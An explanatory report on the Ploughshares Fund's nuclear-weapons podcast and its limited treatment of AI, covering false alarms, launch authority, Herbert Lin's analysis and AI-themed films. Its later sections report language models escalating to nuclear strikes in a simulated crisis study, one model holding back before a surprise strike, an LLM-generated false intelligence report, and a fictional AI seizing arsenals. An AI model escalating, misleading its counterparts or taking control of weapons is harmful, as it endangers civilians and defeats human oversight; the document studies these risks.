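# The Ploughshares Fund's podcast and publications on nuclear weapons and artificial intelligence

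## The foundation and its podcast since 2019

Ploughshares, long known as the Ploughshares Fund, is an American foundation that funds work against nuclear weapons through grants to researchers, campaigners and news organisations. It also publishes under its own name, most regularly through a podcast that began in April 2019 as *Press the Button* and is now called *NukeTalk*. Over seven years the podcast has covered treaties, military budgets, presidential power, the people who live near weapons sites and, lately, films about nuclear war. It has rarely discussed artificial intelligence.

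The foundation dates from 1981, when Sally Lilienthal, a sculptor and philanthropist, invited a few people to her San Francisco living room to discuss how they might change the world. The guests included Lew Butler, a civic leader, and Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. Chamberlain, who rarely said much, told the others that nuclear weapons were a far bigger problem than any other. Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026) quotes Butler on what followed: "There was silence. Then there was consensus. We had a foundation." The world had more than 56,000 nuclear weapons in 1981 and has about 12,000 now.

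Ploughshares pools donations from individuals, families and other foundations, and uses them to make grants to people and organisations. The MacArthur Foundation, for instance, gave it $500,000 in 2021 to seek out new partners and emerging experts, and another $148,734 in 2022 to retain a coordinator who tracked grantees' work and helped several nuclear funders align their grants.

The foundation's early grants went well beyond nuclear weapons. In *Our History*, Ploughshares takes some credit for the American ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and for the treaty against landmines, which entered into force in 1999. It narrowed its work to nuclear weapons in 2009, a year after it had opened a Washington office under a new president, Joseph Cirincione. It also began to lead campaigns as well as fund them. In 2010 it campaigned for ratification of New START, the treaty that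 limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It led another campaign, with nearly 100 other organisations and leaders, to defend the 2015 agreement that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. In 2025, Ploughshares and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) issued a guide for advocates on how to argue against the belief that nuclear weapons keep people safe. Listeners should therefore keep in mind that the podcast comes from an organisation that takes sides.

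Project Ploughshares, the peace research institute of the Canadian Council of Churches, works on some of the same subjects as the Ploughshares Fund but is a separate organisation. It studies disarmament, the arms trade and military uses of new technology, including autonomous weapons. Both names come from the biblical line about beating swords into ploughshares, and anyone who searches for "Ploughshares" together with "AI" may well find the Canadian group.

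### How the United States would order a nuclear strike

Guests on the podcast tend to assume that listeners know roughly how a launch order works. Three terms carry most of the weight.

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. In outline, the American system starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch, and ground radars, which track the missile later in its flight. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, judge whether the signals are real. If they think so, an emergency call connects the president with senior commanders, who set out the options. The president picks one and confirms his or her identity with a code. The Pentagon then sends a short encrypted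 order to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. Computers do some of the work at almost every step, which is why people who worry about nuclear war also worry about hacking, bad data and, increasingly, AI.

Sole authority is the president's power to order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Advisers cannot veto the order, though officers have a duty to refuse an illegal one. Ploughshares has objected to sole authority since its podcast began. The notes to a late 2019 episode describe it as "absolute authority to launch nuclear weapons whenever they want, for whatever reason". In February 2021, the physicist Lisbeth Gronlund explained on the podcast why this power is dangerous and how to avoid leaving the decision to an unhinged president. A September 2024 episode discussed it again before that year's election.

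Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. The case for it is that an enemy knows where the United States' underground missile silos are and could destroy them, so a president who waited might lose the missiles. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so there is no need to rush to launch their missiles. The case against it is that a missile cannot be recalled after launch, so a president who acted on a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

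The president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, and launching on warning, before incoming warheads land, would leave only a few minutes to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take far less. Detection, assessment and the emergency call use up part of that time. The makers of Ploughshares Fund's podcast *Press the Button* estimate that the president would have roughly seven minutes left, and they set the length of the show's news segment, "Early Warning", to match. The estimate applies only to a launch on warning. A president who waited for the warheads to land, or who planned to strike first, would have longer.

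### From a weekly show to themed seasons

Ploughshares Fund released a trailer for its podcast, *Press the Button*, on 11 April 2019 and the first full episode five days later. In that episode, Cirincione interviewed Carol Cohn, founding director of the Consortium on Gender, Security and Human Rights, who became known in the 1980s for a study of how nuclear strategists talk. They discussed the difference between gendered ideas and gendered people, and vulnerability as an inevitable part of being human.

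The show then came out every Tuesday, hosted by Cirincione and Michelle Dover, the foundation's programs director. "Early Warning" was followed by "Listeners' Letters", in which Dover opened an envelope and asked Cirincione a question he had not seen. A long interview filled the rest of the episode. Some episodes also included "In the Silo", a documentary piece with field recordings, such as one from a protest outside the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory in California on the anniversary of Hiroshima. The guest list was strong for a new podcast from a small foundation. In 2019 it included former secretary of state Madeleine Albright, serving members of Congress, and Daniel Ellsberg, who had planned nuclear war at the Pentagon before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. It also included grantees, whom the foundation openly said it meant to interview. Members of the foundation's staff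 discussed the news most weeks.

Cirincione left in mid-2020. Ploughshares Fund (2020) billed the episode of 30 June as his final appearance "(for now)". Emma Belcher succeeded him as president. He had interviewed her on the show the previous autumn, when she ran nuclear grants at the MacArthur Foundation. Tom Collina, the director of policy, took over as Dover's co-host. That summer Collina and William Perry, a former secretary of defense, published *The Button*, a book on presidential control of nuclear weapons. By that autumn the podcast, *Press the Button*, had dropped its letters segment, leaving two regular segments, though the hosts still occasionally answered a listener's question. "Early Warning" still ran for seven minutes.

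Ploughshares' podcast, now called *NukeTalk*, reached its 100th episode on 9 March 2021, and Cirincione returned to discuss the show's history with Belcher. It had averaged almost exactly one episode a week for just under two years, and the hosts kept up roughly that pace for two more. Dover left in the spring of 2022. By then the war in Ukraine and Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats took up a large part of the programme. The foundation also named its annual policy conference in late 2022 after the show, calling it "Press the Button LIVE". The weekly show ended early in 2023, after a special report on the first anniversary of the Russian invasion.

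When the podcast returned that spring, it had themed seasons and far fewer officials. The first season featured people harmed by nuclear weapons, including Mary Dickson, who lived downwind of nuclear tests, and Selina Leem, a climate activist from the Marshall Islands, where the United States set off 67 bombs between 1946 and 1958. "The Shadow of Oppenheimer" followed in July 2023, timed to coincide with Christopher Nolan's film. Its hosts, Angela Kellett and Jacqueline Hsing, spent more time on the people around the Trinity test site, Hiroshima and Nagasaki than on Oppenheimer. "Atomic Assembly", which ran from February to May 2024, covered the places where the American arsenal was built, starting with Hanford in Washington State, and finished with the law that compensates people made ill by radiation.

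Ploughshares changed direction in the same period. In 2023 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest funder of work on nuclear dangers, closed its nuclear programme, and Ploughshares recast itself as a "field builder", an organisation concerned with the health of the whole profession. It did not present the new podcast as a result of this change, but a show about people left out of the nuclear debate suits that aim better than a weekly briefing on Congress and Iran.

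The podcast was renamed *NukeTalk* sometime in these months. At the end of June 2023, the notes on its web page still advertised a second season of *Press the Button*. Apple's podcast directory already listed it as *NukeTalk* in the second half of April 2024, when the newest episode was the one on Oak Ridge, Tennessee. No episode description from the months between mentions a change. The show was most likely renamed when the foundation itself rebranded in 2024, but that is a guess based on the timing. At least one directory still lists the latest episodes under *Press the Button*, with Cirincione as host, while the show's own site now lists episodes from 2019 and 2020 under the *NukeTalk* heading.

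The podcast's next theme was the American election of 2024. "The Nuclear Ballot" opened on 4 September with "Command & Control", about the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and the strategy documents that guide it. Ploughshares' dated episode list for *NukeTalk* shows three more episodes before the vote, then a holiday special on nuclear winter. In January 2025 Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, a former White House arms control official, discussed what Donald Trump's return might mean for nuclear policy.

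After a ten-month gap, the podcast resumed on 25 November 2025 with the "Nuclear Movie Club". Ploughshares (2025) announced that the hosts would discuss ten defining films and what they get right and wrong about nuclear danger. Rebecka Green, the producer, presented most of the season with Scott Strgacich, a fellow at the foundation. The season began with an interview with the screenwriter of *A House of Dynamite* and moved on to older films, including *WarGames* and *Dr. Strangelove*.

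The podcast has released few episodes since April 2026. An episode on *Threads*, the British television film about a nuclear attack on Sheffield, came out on 2 April, and Ploughshares' *NukeTalk* (2026) added one on *The Day After*, its American counterpart, on 6 May. The season ended on 8 June with mock awards. In that episode's notes, Ploughshares' *The Nuclear Movie Club Awards & Conclusion* (2026), the producers announced a hiatus without giving a return date. The June episode was still the newest in the foundation's list, Ploughshares' *Nuke Talk*, on 3 December 2026.

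### How often AI comes up

Pod Engine's podcast directory lists 248 episodes of *NukeTalk* between the trailer and the hiatus, roughly 200 of them from the weekly show. About 100 people have rated the podcast on Apple's American service, at an average of 4.6 out of 5, but it is hard to judge from outside how many people listen. One reviewer on Apple, who claimed to be centre-left, complained that the show was really about "the big grab bag liberal wishlist of policies".

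Each episode has a written description, usually a paragraph that names the guests and their subjects. Eleven of the 222 descriptions checked mention AI, cyberattack or other new weapons technology. Five of the 222 were checked in shortened form, and the 26 not checked are mostly from the first half of 2020.

| Subject in the description | Number | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 4 | Madeleine Albright (December 2019); Ryan Dukeman (August 2021); *WarGames* (December 2025); *Mission: Impossible* (February 2026) |
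| Cyberattack or hacking, without AI | 4 | David Sanger (October 2020); news segment on the SolarWinds hack (December 2020); Herbert Lin (January 2021); John Scott-Railton (January 2022) |
| Hypersonic or anti-satellite weapons only | 3 | Shannon Bugos (October 2021); Terrell Jermaine Starr (November 2021); Lisa Ruth Rand (January 2022) |

AI therefore appears in fewer than one in fifty descriptions, and all new technology together in about one in twenty. Ploughshares Fund mentioned Iran in about half of its 37 descriptions from 2019, and AI in only one. Albright's subject in that one was global security, and the description lists AI as a danger alongside cyber warfare and automated weapons.

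Eight of the eleven episodes fall between October 2020 and January 2022, when the SolarWinds hack and new Chinese and Russian missiles were in the news. After that, none of the descriptions in the count mentions AI or hacking until the episode on *WarGames* in December 2025. During that gap, ChatGPT came out and governments began to argue publicly about AI in nuclear command, while the podcast focused on Ukraine and then on the victims of nuclear testing.

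Episode descriptions are an imprecise guide to how much the podcast has discussed AI. A half-hour conversation can touch on AI without the description mentioning it, and an episode about a film can mention AI only in passing. Descriptions are better evidence of what the producers thought an episode was about, and the producers named AI in four of them in seven years.

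## False alarms, hacking and new weapons: The Button and the interviews

Ploughshares' best-developed argument about computers and nuclear war concerns false warnings rather than AI. In *The Button* (2020) and again on the podcast, William Perry and Tom Collina argue that the United States is more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake than to suffer a surprise attack. Perry had lived through several false alarms as a Pentagon official in the Carter years.

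### Why a mistake is the likelier danger

American planners have long built their nuclear forces to answer a "bolt from the blue", a massive surprise strike by Russia. Perry and Collina consider that danger "vanishingly small". Zack Brown, a policy associate at the foundation, wrote up their podcast interview, in which Collina blamed inertia for the old approach. He said nobody really rethought it after the Soviet Union collapsed, and by then careers and contracts depended on the weapons.

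Perry and Collina worry about a combination of ordinary weaknesses. Sensors and computers sometimes give false warnings of an attack, and a hacker might make them do so. A president who believes the warning has only minutes to launch the silo missiles, decides alone, and may be drunk, ill or mistaken. Whitehead (2020) notes in *Catastrophe by Mistake*, a review of the book, that a government may also feel pressure to act early because it doubts that it could still give orders after the first explosions. Removing any one of these conditions would make a false alarm much less dangerous, so Perry and Collina propose a separate remedy for almost every one.

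The book opens with a fictional story that combines all of them. A cyberattack makes American screens show missiles that don't exist, and the president retaliates for an attack that never happened.

### The alarms of 1979 and 1980

Perry had reason to take the story seriously. One night, when he was an undersecretary of defense, a general at NORAD called to tell him that the warning computer showed 200 missiles on their way, and quickly added that it was a false alarm. Brown dates the call to 1980 and blames a training tape that an operator had left in the system, but those details belong to two separate incidents.

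The alarm of 9 November 1979 began when exercise software simulating a Soviet attack somehow got into NORAD's live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, took a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then another reporting 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he meant to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

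The 46-cent chip failed the following June. Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained the fault to their fellow senators in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD sent messages to the other command posts around the clock to show that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a circuit in the machine that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. At 2:26 a.m. the screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, and more 18 seconds later. (Perry's figure of 200 fits this fault better than the 1979 alarm.) Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific.

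Within minutes the officers on duty decided that the data were wrong. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, each command post was getting different numbers, and the numbers did not look like any plausible attack. The fault came back three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. NORAD then changed the format of the test messages. Duty officers at Strategic Air Command received new instructions to compare NORAD's figures with the sensors' own data, in most circumstances, before alerting the bombers.

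Accounts differ on how close this came to war. The William J. Perry Project, which Perry founded to teach the public about nuclear danger, advertises the book with a chip that "nearly caused World War III". Hart and Goldwater thought the country had not been close to war, because people had caught the computer error. A president would join only the last and most serious of three kinds of emergency conference, and nobody had ever called one of those by October 1980. A critic of Perry and Collina, writing on the defence site Warrior Maven, used Hart and Goldwater's report to dismiss the near miss as greatly exaggerated.

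The critics are right about the events of June 1980, but the next false alarm might not end as well. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that officials might have acted more rashly if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm, or if relations with Moscow had been worse that week. The engineers were also unsure of their diagnosis. Carter's defense secretary told him that NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests, and that an unrelated fault might well cause another alarm. The secretary trusted "human safeguards", meaning people who read the data and could check it against other information.

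### The remedies and the reply from deterrence

Perry and Collina would forbid launch on warning, so that the United States would retaliate only after a nuclear explosion confirmed the attack. They would retire the silo missiles and rely on submarines and bombers. Congress would have to approve any first use of nuclear weapons, while the president kept the power to answer a confirmed attack. They also want to limit missile defences, which they think drive Russia to build more weapons. Whitehead, who writes for a pacifist network, welcomed these proposals but complained that Perry and Collina would keep nuclear-armed submarines for decades.

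In an October 2020 episode, which Brown also wrote up, Collina argued that a president warned of hundreds of incoming missiles should wait. A quick launch would start a nuclear war if the warning were false and would not stop the attack if it were real. Submarines could still retaliate hours or days later, so in neither case does the president need to decide within minutes. Collina also doubted that generals would step in to stop a bad order. He said such an order was more likely to come during an alarm, with everyone short of time, than on the quiet afternoon people tend to imagine. Perry added that launch crews would assume the president knew something they did not.

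Two defenders of the present system think these reforms would make war more likely. W. Michael Guillot, reviewing *The Button* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the Air University journal he edited, pointed out that launch on warning is an option, not an automatic response. He argued that it complicates any Russian plan for a first strike, as do the silo missiles, since an attacker has to aim at every one of them. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, defended sole authority on the grounds that a deterrent must always work when a president needs it and never go off by accident. If Congress could delay an order, enemies might begin to doubt that the deterrent would always work and be tempted to strike.

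Whitlark's objection is strong against a vote before first use, but weaker against the rest of the programme, because Perry and Collina leave the president free to retaliate. She also concedes that an inexperienced leader under stress may lean towards launching, since the system was designed for speed. Guillot's point about the silos is harder to answer, because a country that promises not to launch until a first strike has landed does make the attacker's planning easier. The disagreement is over whether several hundred vulnerable missiles add enough deterrence, on top of the submarines, to justify the risk of a mistaken launch.

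### A worked example: how often is an alarm real?

Guillot also complained that Perry and Collina discuss what could happen but never how likely it is. Nobody has good figures for the chance of a nuclear attack, but an invented example shows why most alarms from a very accurate warning system can be false.

Suppose that the chance of an attack during any one shift at a warning centre is 1 in 10,000. The sensors detect 99% of real attacks, and they raise a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 quiet shifts. An alarm sounds. It is tempting to think that there is a 99% chance of an attack, but the true figure is about 9%:

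(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Over 10 million shifts, there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensors would catch 990 of them. The other 9,999,000 shifts would produce 9,999 false alarms. Roughly ten in every eleven alarms would therefore be false, because quiet shifts are far more common than attacks. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Invented case, over 10 million shifts | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
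|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Sensors detect every attack | 1,000 | 9,999 | 9% |
| False alarms fall tenfold | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Two independent sensors must both raise the alarm | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Crisis: the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100 | 99,000 | 9,900 | 91% |

An AI that was only better at spotting missiles would hardly help. One that cut false alarms tenfold would be a great technical success, but the president would still face about even odds that an alarm was real. How the AI achieved the cut would also matter, because any warning system can raise fewer false alarms by ignoring more faint signals, but it may then miss an attack. Hart and Goldwater called balancing these two risks a continuing problem. In the eighteen months to June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and none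 turned out to be an attack.

A second sensor does far more good, provided it fails for different reasons from the first. The American system already works this way, with infrared satellites and ground radars. An AI that combined both sensors' data into a single assessment could remove this advantage, because one fault in the AI would corrupt everything the commander saw.

Leaders would be right to take the same alarm more seriously in a crisis, when war looked likely. But in the crisis row, 1 alarm in 11 would still be false, and leaders would be more inclined to believe it. That figure also depends on the system working as well in a crisis as in peacetime. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) treats the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. No country has ever recorded a large nuclear missile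 attack, so developers would have to train and test the AI on simulations.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes false alarms more dangerous. An officer who hears that a system is "99% accurate" may treat an alarm as near proof of an attack. The officers of June 1980 avoided this error because they could check the sensors directly and saw nothing.

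### Hacking and new weapons on the podcast

The book's opening scenario came up again on the podcast a few months later, after a real breach. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. In "Hacking the Bomb", released on 12 January 2021, Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at Stanford, discussed cyberattacks and their possible effects on nuclear weapons. According to the episode's description in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast NukeTalk*, the hackers targeted at least 18,000 networks. The description does not mention AI. The episode came out six days after the attack on the US Capitol, and its news segment covered how the nuclear chain of command really works. Three days later, Perry appeared in a bonus episode about Donald Trump's last days in control of the arsenal.

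In March 2021 the filmmaker Cynthia Lazaroff described being in Hawaii in January 2018, when the authorities mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile. In August 2021 Doreen Horschig, a fellow at the foundation, presented a report urging President Biden to make preventing accidental nuclear war central to his nuclear policy review.

The episode of 5 October 2021, "Hyping Hypersonics", covered hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. Shannon Bugos of the Arms Control Association, who had co-written a report on them, discussed how far various countries had got with them and what might reduce the danger. The title suggests some scepticism about the weapons' promise. They matter to the argument of *The Button* because it is harder to tell what a missile is aimed at if it can change course. McDermott (2026), writing on the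 psychology of nuclear leaders, says that both hypersonic missiles and AI increase time pressure and the risk of misperception.

The news segment of the 3 August 2021 episode was partly about AI itself. Ryan Dukeman, a doctoral student at Princeton, shared what the description calls "new ideas about the politics of data and artificial intelligence", and Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists talked about newly discovered Chinese missile silos. The main interview was about the treaty to ban nuclear weapons.

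Apart from Madeleine Albright's, older episodes add nothing on AI. Ploughshares Fund's archive of articles and transcripts from the show has 28 entries for August to November 2019 and January to July 2020, and AI does not appear in the title or opening lines of any of them. It is also absent from the description of "Command & Control", the hour-long episode of September 2024. The guests, who included two journalists from *The New York Times*, discussed who may launch nuclear weapons and how the press covers them in an election year. By then the United States, Britain and France had publicly promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons however they used AI.

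### Herbert Lin on AI, 2025 and 2026

Outside the podcast, Lin has written about AI and nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) starts from the modest claim that machine learning is one more way to program a computer, so it could be used wherever the nuclear forces use computers, which is everywhere. Lin thinks it absurd to let AI decide on a launch, and he knows of no serious proposal to do so, but nobody minds if an officer's word processor completes a sentence. He offers five principles for the hard cases between these extremes.

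He argues that humans must remain the most important part of nuclear command, and that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. If a fully automated chain took in satellite and radar data and gave the president a confident recommendation, the president would still decide, but would know only what the machine had supplied. Automation bias would make it even harder to reject the recommendation.

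Lin also insists that one cannot judge AI apart from the weapons it is used with. A faulty warning is much less dangerous to a country without silo-based missiles. This applies the reasoning of *The Button* to AI, although Lin leaves open whether the United States should scrap those missiles.

He has little hope for treaties that limit military AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing unless they can see the code that it is running. Each country can still restrain itself. Lin considers a use of AI safer when:

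- mistakes cost little;
- businesses already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear right answer to test it against;
- the rest of the system can carry on without it;
- someone can limit the damage if it fails.

Early warning of missile attacks does badly on at least the first four, while planning aircraft maintenance does well on nearly all of them. Lin's last principle is that AI could strengthen human control, for example by flagging signs of trouble among people with access to nuclear weapons.

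His most striking claim is that an AI combining all the sensor data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the exercise behind the November 1979 alarm for a real attack. He reasons that a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would show, so someone had to look outside the data to see the mistake. This is persuasive only if the false data reach every input the AI uses. In 1979, other warning systems showed no launches, and a well-designed AI with its own connection to them could have noticed. The example better supports keeping separate sources of warning, and people who can consult them, than the view that a machine must always fail where a person succeeds.

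By October 2026 Lin's focus had shifted from the sensors to the people who read them. In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI could help cause a nuclear war by flooding leaders with reports faster than they can think, even if it never launches anything or recommends a strike. Some of the reports could be false and others true but misleading. In one of their examples, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads too much into it.

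Paul Slovic is a psychologist known for his work on "psychic numbing", in which feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. The article describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. They could choose to support a nuclear strike on a city to end the war sooner and save American troops. In one group, 31.6% supported a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and in another, 27.6% supported one that would kill 2 million. When participants saw both options together, only 5.1% chose the larger strike, but total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40% because the larger option made the smaller one look moderate.

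Everyone in the experiment had accurate figures, and Slovic and Lin conclude that more accurate AI would not be enough to protect a leader from a terrible decision. The experiment is good evidence for the part of their argument about human judgment, though it surveyed members of the public rather than a president with advisers. It did not test AI. An AI system that drew up a president's options could produce the same effect by choosing what to put side by side, but so could a general briefing the president.

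Slovic and Lin cite a recent case to show the effect of false AI output. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed on CNN that a report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had generated the report with a large language model, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the episode as one that could have led to human extinction. Extinction is a far larger outcome than the planned interception of one ship, and nobody received a warning of incoming missiles. But the false report did reach military planning, and because it came from an analyst, there was no second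 sensor to contradict it.

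## Films about machines and nuclear war: the 2025–26 season

Two of the four episodes whose descriptions mention AI are about films, *WarGames* and *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*, and belong to the "Nuclear Movie Club" season. Rebecka Green and her co-hosts kept the tone chatty, also discussing 1980s parenting and Tom Cruise's stunts on the outside of planes, but Ploughshares wanted to check the films' accuracy and explore their lasting effects on "culture, policy, and public opinion". The notes to an earlier Ploughshares episode, *Pop Culture in the Atomic Age*, described nuclear weapons on screen as "opportunities to educate and call for action".

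The season opened with Noah Oppenheim, a former president of NBC News who wrote *A House of Dynamite* for the director Kathryn Bigelow. In the film, a single missile of unknown origin heads for Chicago from the Pacific, and the president has less than 20 minutes to respond. A month earlier, on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Bateman and Oppenheim's *"A House of Dynamite" Writer on How Nuclear War Works* (2025), Oppenheim had explained that he and Bigelow left the attacker unnamed because they wanted audiences to blame the whole nuclear system, not Russia or North Korea. He said that presidents practically never rehearse for such a day, although officers at Strategic Command told him they do so about 400 times a year.

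AI has a small part in the film and in the discussion of it. Vox's *How AI might actually start a nuclear war* (2025) points out that the film raises the possibility that AI is involved in the strike. But when Jon Bateman, the Carnegie host, mentioned AI among the growing dangers and asked what had prompted the film, Oppenheim talked about Iran and North Korea.

The film is about haste and missing information. Warning satellites miss the launch, so nobody knows who fired. The deadline for a decision is less strict than it looks, though, because one missile could destroy Chicago but could not stop the United States from hitting back. The reasoning in *The Button* implies that the president could wait for the impact, find out who was responsible and then decide.

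### WarGames and Reagan's question

In *WarGames* (1983), many missile officers refuse to turn their launch keys during a surprise drill, so engineers at NORAD replace them with WOPR, a computer that learns by simulating nuclear wars over and over. A teenager dials into it, thinks he has found a new video game and starts a simulated nuclear war. WOPR shows a Soviet attack on NORAD's screens, and the officers take it for a real one. Even after they learn the truth, the computer keeps playing and begins to work out the launch codes. It stops only after playing enough noughts and crosses against itself to learn that some games have no winner.

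The notes for the podcast's 2 December 2025 episode on *WarGames* list AI and NORAD among the film's themes but don't include the hosts' views on them. Ploughshares' *Nuclear Movie Club* adds that security people may know the film better for giving Ronald Reagan "major anxiety" about American cybersecurity.

*Dark Territory*, Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war, recounts how Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on Saturday 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a White House meeting about arms talks and a new missile, he put down his note cards and described the plot while some of the visiting members of Congress tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey answered a week later: "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think."

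Fifteen months later Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145. It gave a leading role to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Civil libertarians in Congress objected, and the subject dropped out of high politics for about a decade.

Kaplan credits Reagan's question with starting all this. It probably sped things up, but the government had already done some work. The White House directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), does not mention the film and directs officials to continue work begun under an earlier directive. A draft in the CIA's files, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is dated 1 September 1983, less than three months after Vessey's answer. That timing would fit either a quick response to Reagan or a revision already under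 way. The published text covers spies and hackers but not the other danger in the film, a computer with control of the missiles.

The film's break-in was realistic because its writers, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, had good advice. They doubted that anyone could reach a military computer over public phone lines, so they asked Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had helped design NORAD's software. He told them that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware had warned about the dangers of networked computers in a 1967 conference paper, and the chief scientist of the Pentagon's new network had begged not to be saddled with security requirements. Reagan got much the same warning as Ware's from the film in 1983.

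### The Final Reckoning

The villain of *The Final Reckoning* (2025) is an AI called the Entity, which takes over one country's nuclear arsenal after another. Green discussed the film on 12 February 2026 with Alex Hall, Ploughshares' senior manager of impact. According to Ploughshares' *Mission Impossible(s)*, they talked about the growing role of nuclear weapons over the eight films, the appeal of a lone hero and the latest film's "positioning of AI threats". That phrase doesn't show whether they praised or criticised the film's treatment of AI.

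The plot has one good idea about nuclear risk, which is that the Entity could cause a nuclear war through human fear before it launches anything. The American president comes under pressure to strike the other nuclear powers before the Entity can take her missiles too.

### Would a government hand over the decision?

Both films conflate three dangers that need different precautions. A government might give a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons, a machine might seize that power, or a machine might mislead the people who hold it.

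Peter W. Singer, who writes about war and technology, thinks no government is likely to give AI the power to launch nuclear weapons. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he begins with technical obstacles: there is no real training data, and an enemy could manipulate what an AI relied on. An American defence law for 2025 calls for a human in the loop, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch.

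Singer's main argument is that politicians trust their own judgment. He doubts that they would let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. He also sees little military demand for AI in nuclear decisions. Commanders want AI to find moving targets, such as hidden missile launchers and drones, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly aimed at large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions, although a secret programme might not publish its requests.

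This is convincing about formal delegation, but Singer is too quick to dismiss the risk from AI advice. He says that leaders would not blindly follow an AI against their own judgment, which does not answer Lin's worry about a president who knows only what the machine has supplied. Waslekar (2025) makes a similar complaint in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn't*. He calls the nuclear powers' assurances that humans remain in the loop "true but misleading", because the same countries use AI to detect threats and select targets.

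### Language models in a simulated crisis

Singer was writing partly in response to a King's College London study that had made headlines that February. In the study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

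On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended move and then chose its actual move. Both sides moved at the same time, picking from 30 options, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

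At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. News reports muddled this figure, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* put it at about 75%. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

The table turns Payne's percentages back into counts. Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself.

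| Model | Used battlefield nuclear weapons | Threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the circumstances. In open-ended games, it used nuclear weapons once in six appearances and lost every match against another model. In games with a fixed final turn, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. In one game, it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent, Gemini, expected more restraint. GPT-5.2 then ordered a wave of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

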